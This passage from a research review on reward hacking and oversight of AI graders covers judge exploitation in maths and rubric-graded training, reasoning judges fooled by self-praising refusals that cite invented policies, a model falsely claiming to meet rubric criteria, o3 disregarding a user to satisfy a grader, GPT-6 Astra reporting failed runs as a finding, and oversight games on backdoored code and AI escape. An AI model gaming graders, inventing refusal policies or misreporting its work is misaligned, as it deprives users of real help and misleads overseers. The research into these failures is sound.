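Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they held up better under optimization. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy only acted like stopping training earlier. It gave no better quality at the same distance, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. They also calculated that if developers retrained the reward model at regular intervals, dividing the same distance into k stages, the final quality would increase by β d log k, provided α and β stayed constant.

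For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error accounts for most of the β term. Random error can't explain the fall. If the score were the true quality plus independent noise, and both followed a bell curve, picking answers with higher scores would still raise quality on average, though by less than the increase in score.

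*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. But the 2022 study measured quality with a reward model, so it couldn't register mistakes that human raters would make. It also tested only two sizes of policy and, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data. The policies were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might no longer hold once policies could.

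### School mathematics under a fixed judge

The curves show a grader that helps before it does harm, but Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found little sign of the helpful phase. The policies were two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 school word problems before training. Each judge was a general language model that stayed fixed throughout training and saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. It had to say whether the final answer was correct, and its confidence in "Yes" was the reward.

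The table shows the results for the smaller policy after 150 steps. The second column gives the probability, before training, that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last two columns compare the start of training with step 150 for the share accepted, and with steps 101 to 150 for the false positive rate.

| Judge | Chance of ranking correctly | Policy's accuracy (33% at the start) | Answers accepted | False positive rate |
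|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 9% | 68%, then 100% | 45%, then 99% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 2% | 62%, then 100% | 43%, then 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 11% | 60%, then 91% | 45%, then 91% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 21% | 59%, then 94% | 27%, then 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 30% | 60%, then 88% | 28%, then 76% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 25% | 57%, then 91% | 27%, then 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 33% | 47%, then 58% | 16%, then 47% |

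When the model was trained against the 3B Qwen judge, the judge's approval rate rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the 7B Qwen judge, accuracy held and approval rose only from 47% to 58%. But even this judge ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers the model wrote during training, three times its original rate.

The judges accepted ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task was to find the total. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1. Such slips were about as common among the wrong answers the 7B judge accepted (9 of 40) as among those the 1.5B judge accepted (10 of 40), so better judges were not simply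 better at catching bad sums.

A developer who looked only at accuracy during training could have missed the problem. Under the 3B judge, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on its training answers rose from 51% to 74%. During training, the policy picks each word at random according to its probabilities, which produces more mistakes than always choosing the likeliest word. Wang checked both methods on the 200 test problems after 50 steps. Accuracy had risen by 23 points with random choices but by only 3.5 points with the likeliest words, too little to distinguish from chance, so the policy had become more consistent without detectably improving its best answers.

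Wang also trained both policies with the answer key instead of a judge. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points on 500 test problems, so the training method could work and the judges had held that policy back. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Something other than the judges may therefore have kept it from improving, though its accuracy didn't collapse with the answer key as it did under the weakest judges.

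In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training raised the share of answers the judge passed from 72% to 94%, while the policy's accuracy on the same kind of problem stayed near 20%. The policy's wrong answers became more convincing to the original judge. With 8-billion-parameter models, that judge accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 93% afterward. It had been the strictest of three judges but ended up accepting the most, so a low false positive rate before training is limited evidence that the rate will stay low.

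### The judge's quality or the capability gap

Wang's main purpose was to find out whether the damage depends on the capability gap between the judge and the policy, or on how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, whichever policy wrote them. Kenton and colleagues, in their work on debate, pointed to the gap, writing that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy." If so, every judge will eventually fail unless it improves as fast as the policies do. Under the second account, a good enough judge might stay safe as policies improve.

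To compare the accounts, Wang needed a measure of damage that allowed for the mistakes each judge made at the start:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR₀ is the false positive rate before training, so h is 0 if that rate stays the same and 1 if the judge ends up accepting every wrong answer. For the 7B Qwen judge and the smaller policy, h is about (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or 0.37.

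The most direct evidence against the gap account comes from comparing two combinations of judge and policy. The 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy, whether Wang measured the lead by size or by skill. If the gap account were right, h should have taken at least as long to reach 0.3 with the 3B judge as with the 7B judge. It took about 17 steps with the 3B judge and 45 with the 7B judge, and h later settled at 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. A second pair of combinations gave the same result.

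Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, the final damage correlated at −0.69 with the judge's quality and −0.30 with the gap. Judge quality seems to be the better explanation, but the 95% interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so the experiment can't formally distinguish the two explanations.

More runs of the same combinations wouldn't help much to distinguish the gap from the judge's quality. Wang calculated the gap as the judge's quality minus the policy's accuracy, both on a logarithmic scale. For any one policy, the accuracy is constant, so the two measures rank the judges in the same order. Distinguishing them requires comparing policies, and there were only two, both small. The 12 combinations also shared judges, so they were not independent pieces of evidence.

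The gap account is mainly a warning about judges weaker than the policy, but in 11 of the 12 combinations the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the twelfth, the two solved about the same share of problems (58.5% for the judge and 61% for the policy), although the judge had 0.6 billion parameters and the policy 1.5 billion. The damage was no worse than with a 1.5B judge, but h had already reached 0.97 with that judge, which left almost no room for a worse result.

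Kenton and colleagues used a judge weaker than the policy, and found that weakening it further sped up the hacking. But weakening the judge while the policy stays the same both makes it worse at judging and widens the gap between the two, so either account predicts this result. A better test would keep one judge and vary the policy from well below the judge's ability to well above it. The closest existing results show little effect of policy size. Gao and colleagues found that quality peaked at almost the same distance for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the same judge to a similar extent. None of these policies was far enough ahead of its judge for the results to rule out a sudden change at a larger gap.

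Size is also a poor guide to a judge's quality. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, h settled at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Wang's measure of quality may not apply to judges trained for the job. Lyu and colleagues' more accurate judge, which accepted "{", was a specially trained verifier.

### Rubrics that reward what is present

When a judge grades with a rubric, it marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

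$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. The grading can go wrong because the judge marks the criteria badly or because the criteria leave something out.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from Scale AI, separates these two faults. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria for which the Qwen model had newly earned credit but which all three leading models rejected.

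With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely touched on the right topic.

A better judge therefore corrected much of the first fault, but not the second. The researchers had the three leading models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original model. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less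 concise.

The weighting of the rubrics suggests why. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer about a drug should mention than to list every false statement an answer might include. If a longer answer adds three required facts and two false ones, its score goes up unless a criterion covers the errors.

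During training, the share of containing criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The researchers didn't vary the balance of the rubrics to test whether it caused these changes. They also ran each training setup only once, and the judges who preferred the original answers were language models, not doctors or scientists.

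### What the remedies recover

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls, but developers can't use the training judge's score to decide when, because it keeps rising. The Scale AI researchers found a signal that developers can calculate from the policy itself, without a stronger judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This difference shrank as the policy learned to meet the rubric without seeing it. In training with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the three leading models' scores peaked.

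Another remedy is to make the rubric harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly ignored 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They graded all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening with a tidy summary to look well organized, then earns nothing on the many steps that ignore that criterion.

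The tests used Qwen3 models, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the better measure of quality. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions | Training | Best score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | Half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
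| Scientific | Full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Scientific | Half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

On scientific questions, the late score with the full rubric was 17 points below its peak, and dropout recovered 7 of those points. On medical questions, it recovered 2 of the 3 points lost. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slows the decline, and a developer who could identify the peak and stop training there would gain little from it. Even with dropout, the model's score on scientific questions had fallen more than 16 points from its peak by step 600.

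Part of the remaining problem is that rubrics contain overlapping criteria. If three criteria ask for nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped them as a block, which improved results at every model size. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's answers, left the late medical score at 27.0%, lower than with no remedy, possibly because it concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

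Stricter grading helps with a cruder trick, in which the model claims to meet the grading criteria. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a teacher's answers and then on rubric scores, and it learned to make such claims. Asked to derive a physics result, it described the steps of a derivation without giving one, and added that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. By step 600, a keyword search flagged similar language in 75.2% of the model's answers. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

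For their final comparisons, the researchers had a different judge quote the passage that met each criterion, and they checked that the quotation was real. They also changed the first stage of training so that the model wrote its own answers while a larger teacher model that could see the rubric guided it word by word. The keyword search then flagged only 1.7% of answers after training on rubric scores, though it could find only tricks that someone had thought to look for. Regrading hardly changed the average score (0.894 to 0.889).

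### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that works through an answer before scoring it should be harder to fool with surface features. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Meta. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies, including Llama 3.1 8B, on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps.

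Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Its score from the training judge approached 9 while its score from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A drift penalty and rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B didn't prevent it either.

Under the reasoning judges, the score from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The Llama policy used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected: it refused the request and justified the refusal with an invented policy. By the standard the researchers had chosen, however, reasoning had solved the problem. In one answer, the policy was asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. It refused, saying that platform policy forbade writing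 essays. It also added a line marking the end of the response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

The refusals fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and the small judge that had supplied the reward. The researchers rewrote the large model's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but it still gave the refusals high scores. The trick even worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. A policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86.2% on hard prompts, partly by inventing extra requirements that its own answer met and the competing answer didn't.

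Reasoning in the judge therefore changed the form of the hacking. When the judge did not reason, the policy exploited errors specific to that small judge, and a stronger model could detect the damage. Training against a reasoning judge instead led the policy to exploit errors that several judges shared. One likely reason is that the reasoning judges had learned to reason like GPT-OSS-120B and so acquired its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them the large model's reasoning, the policies hacked in the usual way, and GPT-OSS-120B gave them low scores. Judges that wrote less reasoning also led to more ordinary hacking.

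An ordinary test of the judges would not have predicted these results. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet policies trained under the two behaved completely differently. One policy produced the most successful tricks, and the other two did less well on Arena-Hard. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, and newer judges might reject a refusal that praises itself. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to deceive much stronger judges without training against them, and the researchers discovered this only by reading its outputs.

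## How graders fare on unfamiliar tasks and stronger models

Graders can also fail when nobody has trained a policy against them. Developers build a grader from one set of answers, then use it on answers from newer models, on harder problems or on other kinds of work. A reward model trained on short algebra solutions might have to score a solution ten times as long, an olympiad problem or a legal argument. Each of these is a distribution shift, and a grader that handles one may fail on another.

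### A new style of answer

Ordinary mathematics models usually write solutions that go straight from the question to the answer. Reasoning models, which think at length before answering, also comment on their progress, doubt a result or go back to try another method. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models on the output of seven language models. The reward models improved results for the ordinary mathematics models but not for the reasoning models, whose results sometimes got worse. Reasoning models may have had less room to improve, but that doesn't easily explain the declines.

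The way process reward models combine their scores may be part of the problem. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, so one bad step keeps the overall score low whatever comes after it. This is reasonable for a conventional solution, where an early mistake usually spoils the answer, but a reasoning model may notice its mistake and correct it.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) proposes a reward model that can follow such corrections. For each step, it estimates the probability that the step breaks sound reasoning and the probability that it repairs faulty reasoning. In its simplest form, the idea amounts to

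$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,(1-b_t) + (1-s_{t-1})\,r_t$$

Here s_t is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, and b_t and r_t are the probabilities of a break and a repair. Suppose s is 0.95 and the next step has a 0.9 chance of breaking the reasoning and no chance of repairing it. Then s falls to about 0.10. If the following step has a 0.9 chance of repairing the mistake and no chance of adding another, s rises to 0.91, whereas multiplication would have kept it from rising above 0.10.

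Dontsov and colleagues point to a different cause, the reward model's sensitivity to formatting. Using linear probes, they found that its reward predictions followed different patterns for reasoning models than for other models. They then trained sparse autoencoders on a Qwen process reward model. Of the reasoning features they analyzed, 80% responded to spacing, punctuation and unusual characters rather than mathematical content.

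That figure is a share of features, and a group of features may have a much larger or smaller share of the influence on the score. Suppose 80 formatting features each move the score by 0.01 and 20 mathematical features each move it by 0.2. The formatting features make up 80% of the features but have only 17% of the influence. Their influence could be measured directly by switching them off and scoring the solutions again, as researchers did with the gender features in the biography classifier.

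The count also depends on how researchers choose which features to examine. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compared 1,000 high-reward solutions with 1,000 low-reward ones. The high-reward solutions were longer, so a feature that separated the two groups might respond to completeness rather than the quality of the reasoning. Similarly, reasoning models' answers differ from those of conventional models in both layout and content, so a search for features that distinguish them is likely to find many that respond to layout. The 80% figure therefore makes formatting a plausible cause of the failure, but it doesn't establish how much of the failure formatting explains.

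### Harder problems

Graders have done better on harder problems in a familiar format than on unfamiliar tasks. This matters for oversight because people could label the problems they can solve, train a grader on those labels, and use it on problems they can't. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on competition mathematics problems of difficulty 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions to problems of difficulty 1 to 5. Their best method, weighted voting, adds up the reward model's scores for all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% accuracy on a test covering all five levels. Unweighted voting among 256 solutions gave between 43% and 46%, depending on the training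 data. The advantage of weighted voting was greatest on the harder problems.

The same approach helped with programming. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on introductory problems and had it choose among 16 programs. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved to 10.7%, from 6.0% when the generating model wrote only its most likely program. At competition level, the share rose from one problem in 100 to three.

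The researchers then trained a small policy against the reward model, and most of the improvement was on easy problems. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on levels 4 and 5. With other training data, it rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easy levels and from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard ones. The test had about 260 hard problems, so the policy solved only about seven more of them in the first case and three more in the second. The researchers also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on separate problems from all five levels. An overseer couldn't do this with problems that nobody could solve, because it wouldn't have the answers.

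A grader may be able to judge answers to problems that it can't solve. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) calls a reward model a verifier if it scores every correct answer to a question above every wrong one by at least some fixed margin. The paper proves that a model can learn to be a verifier without learning to produce correct answers. Its experiment used routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are hard to find in a large network but easy to check.

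The result also matters for how developers should build graders. An implicit reward model scores an answer based on how likely the model is to write it after training, rather than through a separate output. Such graders generalize worse than ones with a separate score, and the proof rules out the explanation that they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them.

Other evidence comes from models that answer questions instead of grading them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models given easy examples, hard examples or none, and tested all of them on hard questions. They measured the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy ones provided:

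$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

SGR stands for supervision gap recovered. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. In science, mathematics and general knowledge, SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. Hase and colleagues think easy examples bring out skills that the model already has and can use at any level of difficulty. They also found that easy examples can be the better choice when hard ones have more labeling errors. They noted that the benefit might shrink if the difference in difficulty were large enough.

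A later paper, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), supports that warning. It sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels by how well language models answered them. Training at one level helped less the further the test level was from it, whether the test was harder or easier. This need not contradict the earlier result, because training on high-school questions may help with college questions and still do little for research problems. Overseers would most need help with the largest jumps, from problems that people can check to problems that nobody can check.

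Models may handle a change in difficulty better than a change in form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on simpler versions of a task and tested them on more complex ones. Every training method except ordinary fine-tuning on examples improved the results. When the researchers kept the procedure the same but presented it in another form, the benefit was almost zero or negative. The models were solving tasks, not grading answers, so this is only indirect evidence about graders, but it is consistent with process reward models handling harder problems while failing on the output of reasoning models.

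A rule-based grading program can check a very hard problem if the answer is a number, but it often fails when the answer is a complicated mathematical object that can be written in many ways. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a model trained with such a program scored 35.7% when its training problems had hard-to-check answers and 39.6% when they had easily checked ones. The researchers attribute the difference to more accurate rewards. When a language model that reasoned before grading replaced the program, the score reached 43.2%.

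### A new kind of task

In 2023, Clymer and colleagues built 69 distribution shifts of eight kinds to test whether reward models trained to judge instruction-following in one domain could judge it in another. By default, the reward models didn't learn to judge whether an answer followed its instructions, and instead favored answers that resembled ordinary internet text. Methods that used the models' internal representations generalized better than standard training, but still often confused following instructions with other behavior that had accompanied it in the training data. Reward models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are better evidence of how reward models can fail than of how often they fail now.

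Process reward models still have trouble outside mathematics. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextPRM*, attribute this to a shortage of training data in other fields and to reward models learning the facts of one subject. They propose training a reward model to judge whether the steps of an argument fit together, which depends less on the subject. A grader trained this way might be useful in more fields, but it wouldn't catch a wrong solution whose steps fit together.

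For open-ended work, researchers often return to grading by hand. The research group Epoch AI gives AI models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research, designing graphics and writing short articles. A model's score is the share of rubric items it meets, judged by the standard Epoch expects of employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, six models attempted 11 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65% (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues consider this a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person.

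Epoch graded newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index, a single number that combines the results of many benchmarks. The two models roughly tie on the index, but grading by hand found a difference between them. Benchmarks tend to include tasks that are easy to grade, so an index built from them may be a poor measure of how well models do work that requires judgment.

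A single number can also hide differences between fields that benchmarks do cover. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the full index but three points behind on software engineering, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

One failure from the October tests shows why such work is hard to grade automatically. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word budgets so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader that read only the report would have seen a clear result supported by numbers. To catch the mistake, it would have had to examine the setup to find out why the runs failed.

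Models are also poor judges of their own open-ended work. In Epoch's November tests, they preferred their own output to better work by people. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability doesn't reduce this bias and can make it worse. A developer who used a leading model to grade its own work on a new kind of task could therefore conclude that it had already overtaken people.

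An example of good work can help human graders. In the Remote Labor Index, graders compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that graders judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as the professional's in 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The comparison gives graders a standard even for work they couldn't do themselves, but someone must pay for a professional version of every project.

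### A model more capable than its overseer

A grader may know the style, difficulty and kind of task but face a model more capable than any it has overseen before. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat this as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight. Each model receives an Elo rating for its skill in each role, as chess players do. The overseer's chance of winning is

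$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the opponent's. Equal ratings give 50%. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer's chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game, which can differ from general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings. In their theory, a model needs some minimum ability to play a game at all. Above that minimum, skill rises steadily with ability until further ability makes no difference, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw.

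They tested language models in four games. The last column of the table gives their estimate of the overseer's chance of success against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of a more capable overseer | Effect of a more capable opponent | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one secret enemy among six players | Overseer wins more | Opponent wins more, but the effect is smaller | 13.5% |
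| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer wins more | Little change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Overseer wins slightly more | Opponent wins much more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | Overseer wins more | Little change | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

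The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. An overseer 500 points less capable than its opponent is then 100 points behind at the game and wins 36% of the time. With two models of intermediate ability between them, each overseer faces an opponent only 167 points more capable, so it is 233 points ahead and wins about 79% of the time. All three checks must succeed, which happens about 50% of the time. If the game favors the opponent from the start, extra steps generally don't help, because each one is another chance to fail.

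The capability gap seems to matter less in some games than in others. In Debate and Wargames, the overseer's general ability affected the results, but the opponent's had little effect. This fits inconclusive evidence from training that a judge's own quality matters more than the gap between it and the policy. Stronger opponents gained most in Backdoor Code, but mainly because they were better at writing a backdoor that worked. They were no better at hiding a working backdoor.

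Engels and colleagues asked the models to act deceptively, but models that had learned to deceive might behave differently. The estimates also assume that the steps in a chain succeed or fail independently. If one overseer's blind spot passes to the next, the steps would tend to fail together, so the estimates could be badly wrong.

### Noticing a shift without gold labels

An overseer with gold labels can simply measure how often the grader is wrong on new answers. Without them, one cheap option is to compare two graders. When they give opposite verdicts on whether an answer is correct, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on a share D of the answers, their error rates, e₁ and e₂, satisfy

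$$e_1 + e_2 \ge D$$

Suppose two graders disagree on 6% of familiar answers and 30% of answers from a new model. Their average error rate on the new answers must be at least 15%, and the overseer can work this out without knowing which verdicts are right. Low disagreement doesn't show that the error rate is low, because two graders can make the same mistakes, as the judges that accepted invented refusals did. The graders should therefore differ as much as possible in their training data and in how they work.

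A developer could also look for signs that a grader is uncertain. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* is about search methods that use a process reward model to decide which lines of reasoning to continue. With more computing power, the search reaches more unfamiliar reasoning that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The paper guides the search with a second model trained to predict when the scores are unreliable. But the second model also learns from examples, so it may also be unreliable on answers unlike those examples.

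Spot checks by experts give more direct evidence. Ye and Benton (2026) used them in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* while training models to write short stories and plan alignment experiments, with Claude Opus models in place of human experts. In their prompt-based method, the expert graded about 100 new outputs after every 50 training steps, and they updated the grader if the expert's scores had fallen significantly. These checks, together with choosing between versions of the grader, used most of the expert gradings in that method. The same kind of check could reveal a shift unrelated to training.

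To improve the grader, Ye and Benton also tried having the expert grade the outputs on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, or those on which its scores differed most from the expert's. Neither method improved the grader more than choosing outputs at random. Random selection also gives a fair estimate of the error rate, which is useful for detecting a shift.

Suppose 10% of the answers a grader accepts are normally wrong, but an expert checks 100 randomly chosen accepted answers from a new model and finds 20 wrong. Chance typically moves such a count by about three, so an increase of ten is strong evidence that the error rate has risen, while an increase of three wouldn't be. If a new kind of error affects only 1% of answers, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. The expert must also be able to recognize the errors, and experts missed more than half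 of those researchers planted in evaluations of teaching videos.

Planted errors don't require an expert to find them, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. In the Backdoor Code game, a model changes a program so that it still passes the original tests but gives the wrong output on one chosen input, and the overseer has to spot the change. A developer could plant similar errors in both familiar and new answers. If the grader catches 90% of them in the familiar answers and 60% in the new ones, the developer has evidence that the grader is less reliable on the new ones, without having labeled any of the original answers. The developer could also make harmless layout changes to check whether the grader is just reacting to edits.

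The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the grader misses. If it catches 60% of the planted errors and correctly flags 30 real ones, there are probably about 50 real errors, and it has missed about 20. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. They may be harder, since Engels and colleagues concede that people would often find their backdoors obvious. Still, one of the successful backdoors got past all but three of the models that inspected it. An input that triggers the fault proves that a program has one, but for a research plan or a philosophical argument, the overseer would first have to know what counts as an error.

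## Does a better grader help once models aim to please it?

Most of the policies in the training experiments found their graders' errors by trial and error. A more capable policy could instead work out what the grader will reward and write its answer to match. If the grader is accurate, such a policy will usually write correct answers. But it writes them because it predicts that the grader will reward them, and grading the answers can't reveal this.

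*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may score the model in training or in a test, or monitor it in use. This definition excludes much ordinary reward hacking. For example, a coding model might mark every difficult test as "skip" only because training rewarded that habit, without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, would stop basing its behavior on the tests if it came to believe that they no longer affected its score.

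Some models write this kind of reasoning down. In one case, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that a grader would reward even ones. The model explicitly disregarded the user. The researchers chose this example because it was striking. Written reasoning is a poor basis for measuring grader awareness, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that reads the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 and detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

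### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, did this with invented documents, much as Anthropic had done for its auditing game. These memos, news articles and papers described a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite. The researchers trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy does what it believes the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

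The first preferences were about trivial points of Python style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, half about each party. The documents described what the parties wanted but never how an AI model behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have taken much less effort, but a capable model may not believe them, or may recognize that it is being tested. When the researchers tried it, GPT-5.5 identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted code in the users' style.

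The documents describe a second party's preference because earlier versions described only one, and models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. One model that had read about a fictional European law on coding style concluded that OpenAI's leadership must want the same style. A model that adopted the grader's style might likewise have been trying to serve its users. Giving the grader and the users conflicting preferences rules this out.

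The measure compares how often the two copies use a style, f:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here R₁ is the share of the first copy's programs that use f, and R₂ is the same share for the second copy. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers f and the other party prefers the alternative. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. If f is double quotation marks, and 80% of the first copy's programs and 30% of the second's use them, the gap is 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.2. The formula uses logarithms because a percentage already close to 0 or 100 has little room to move.

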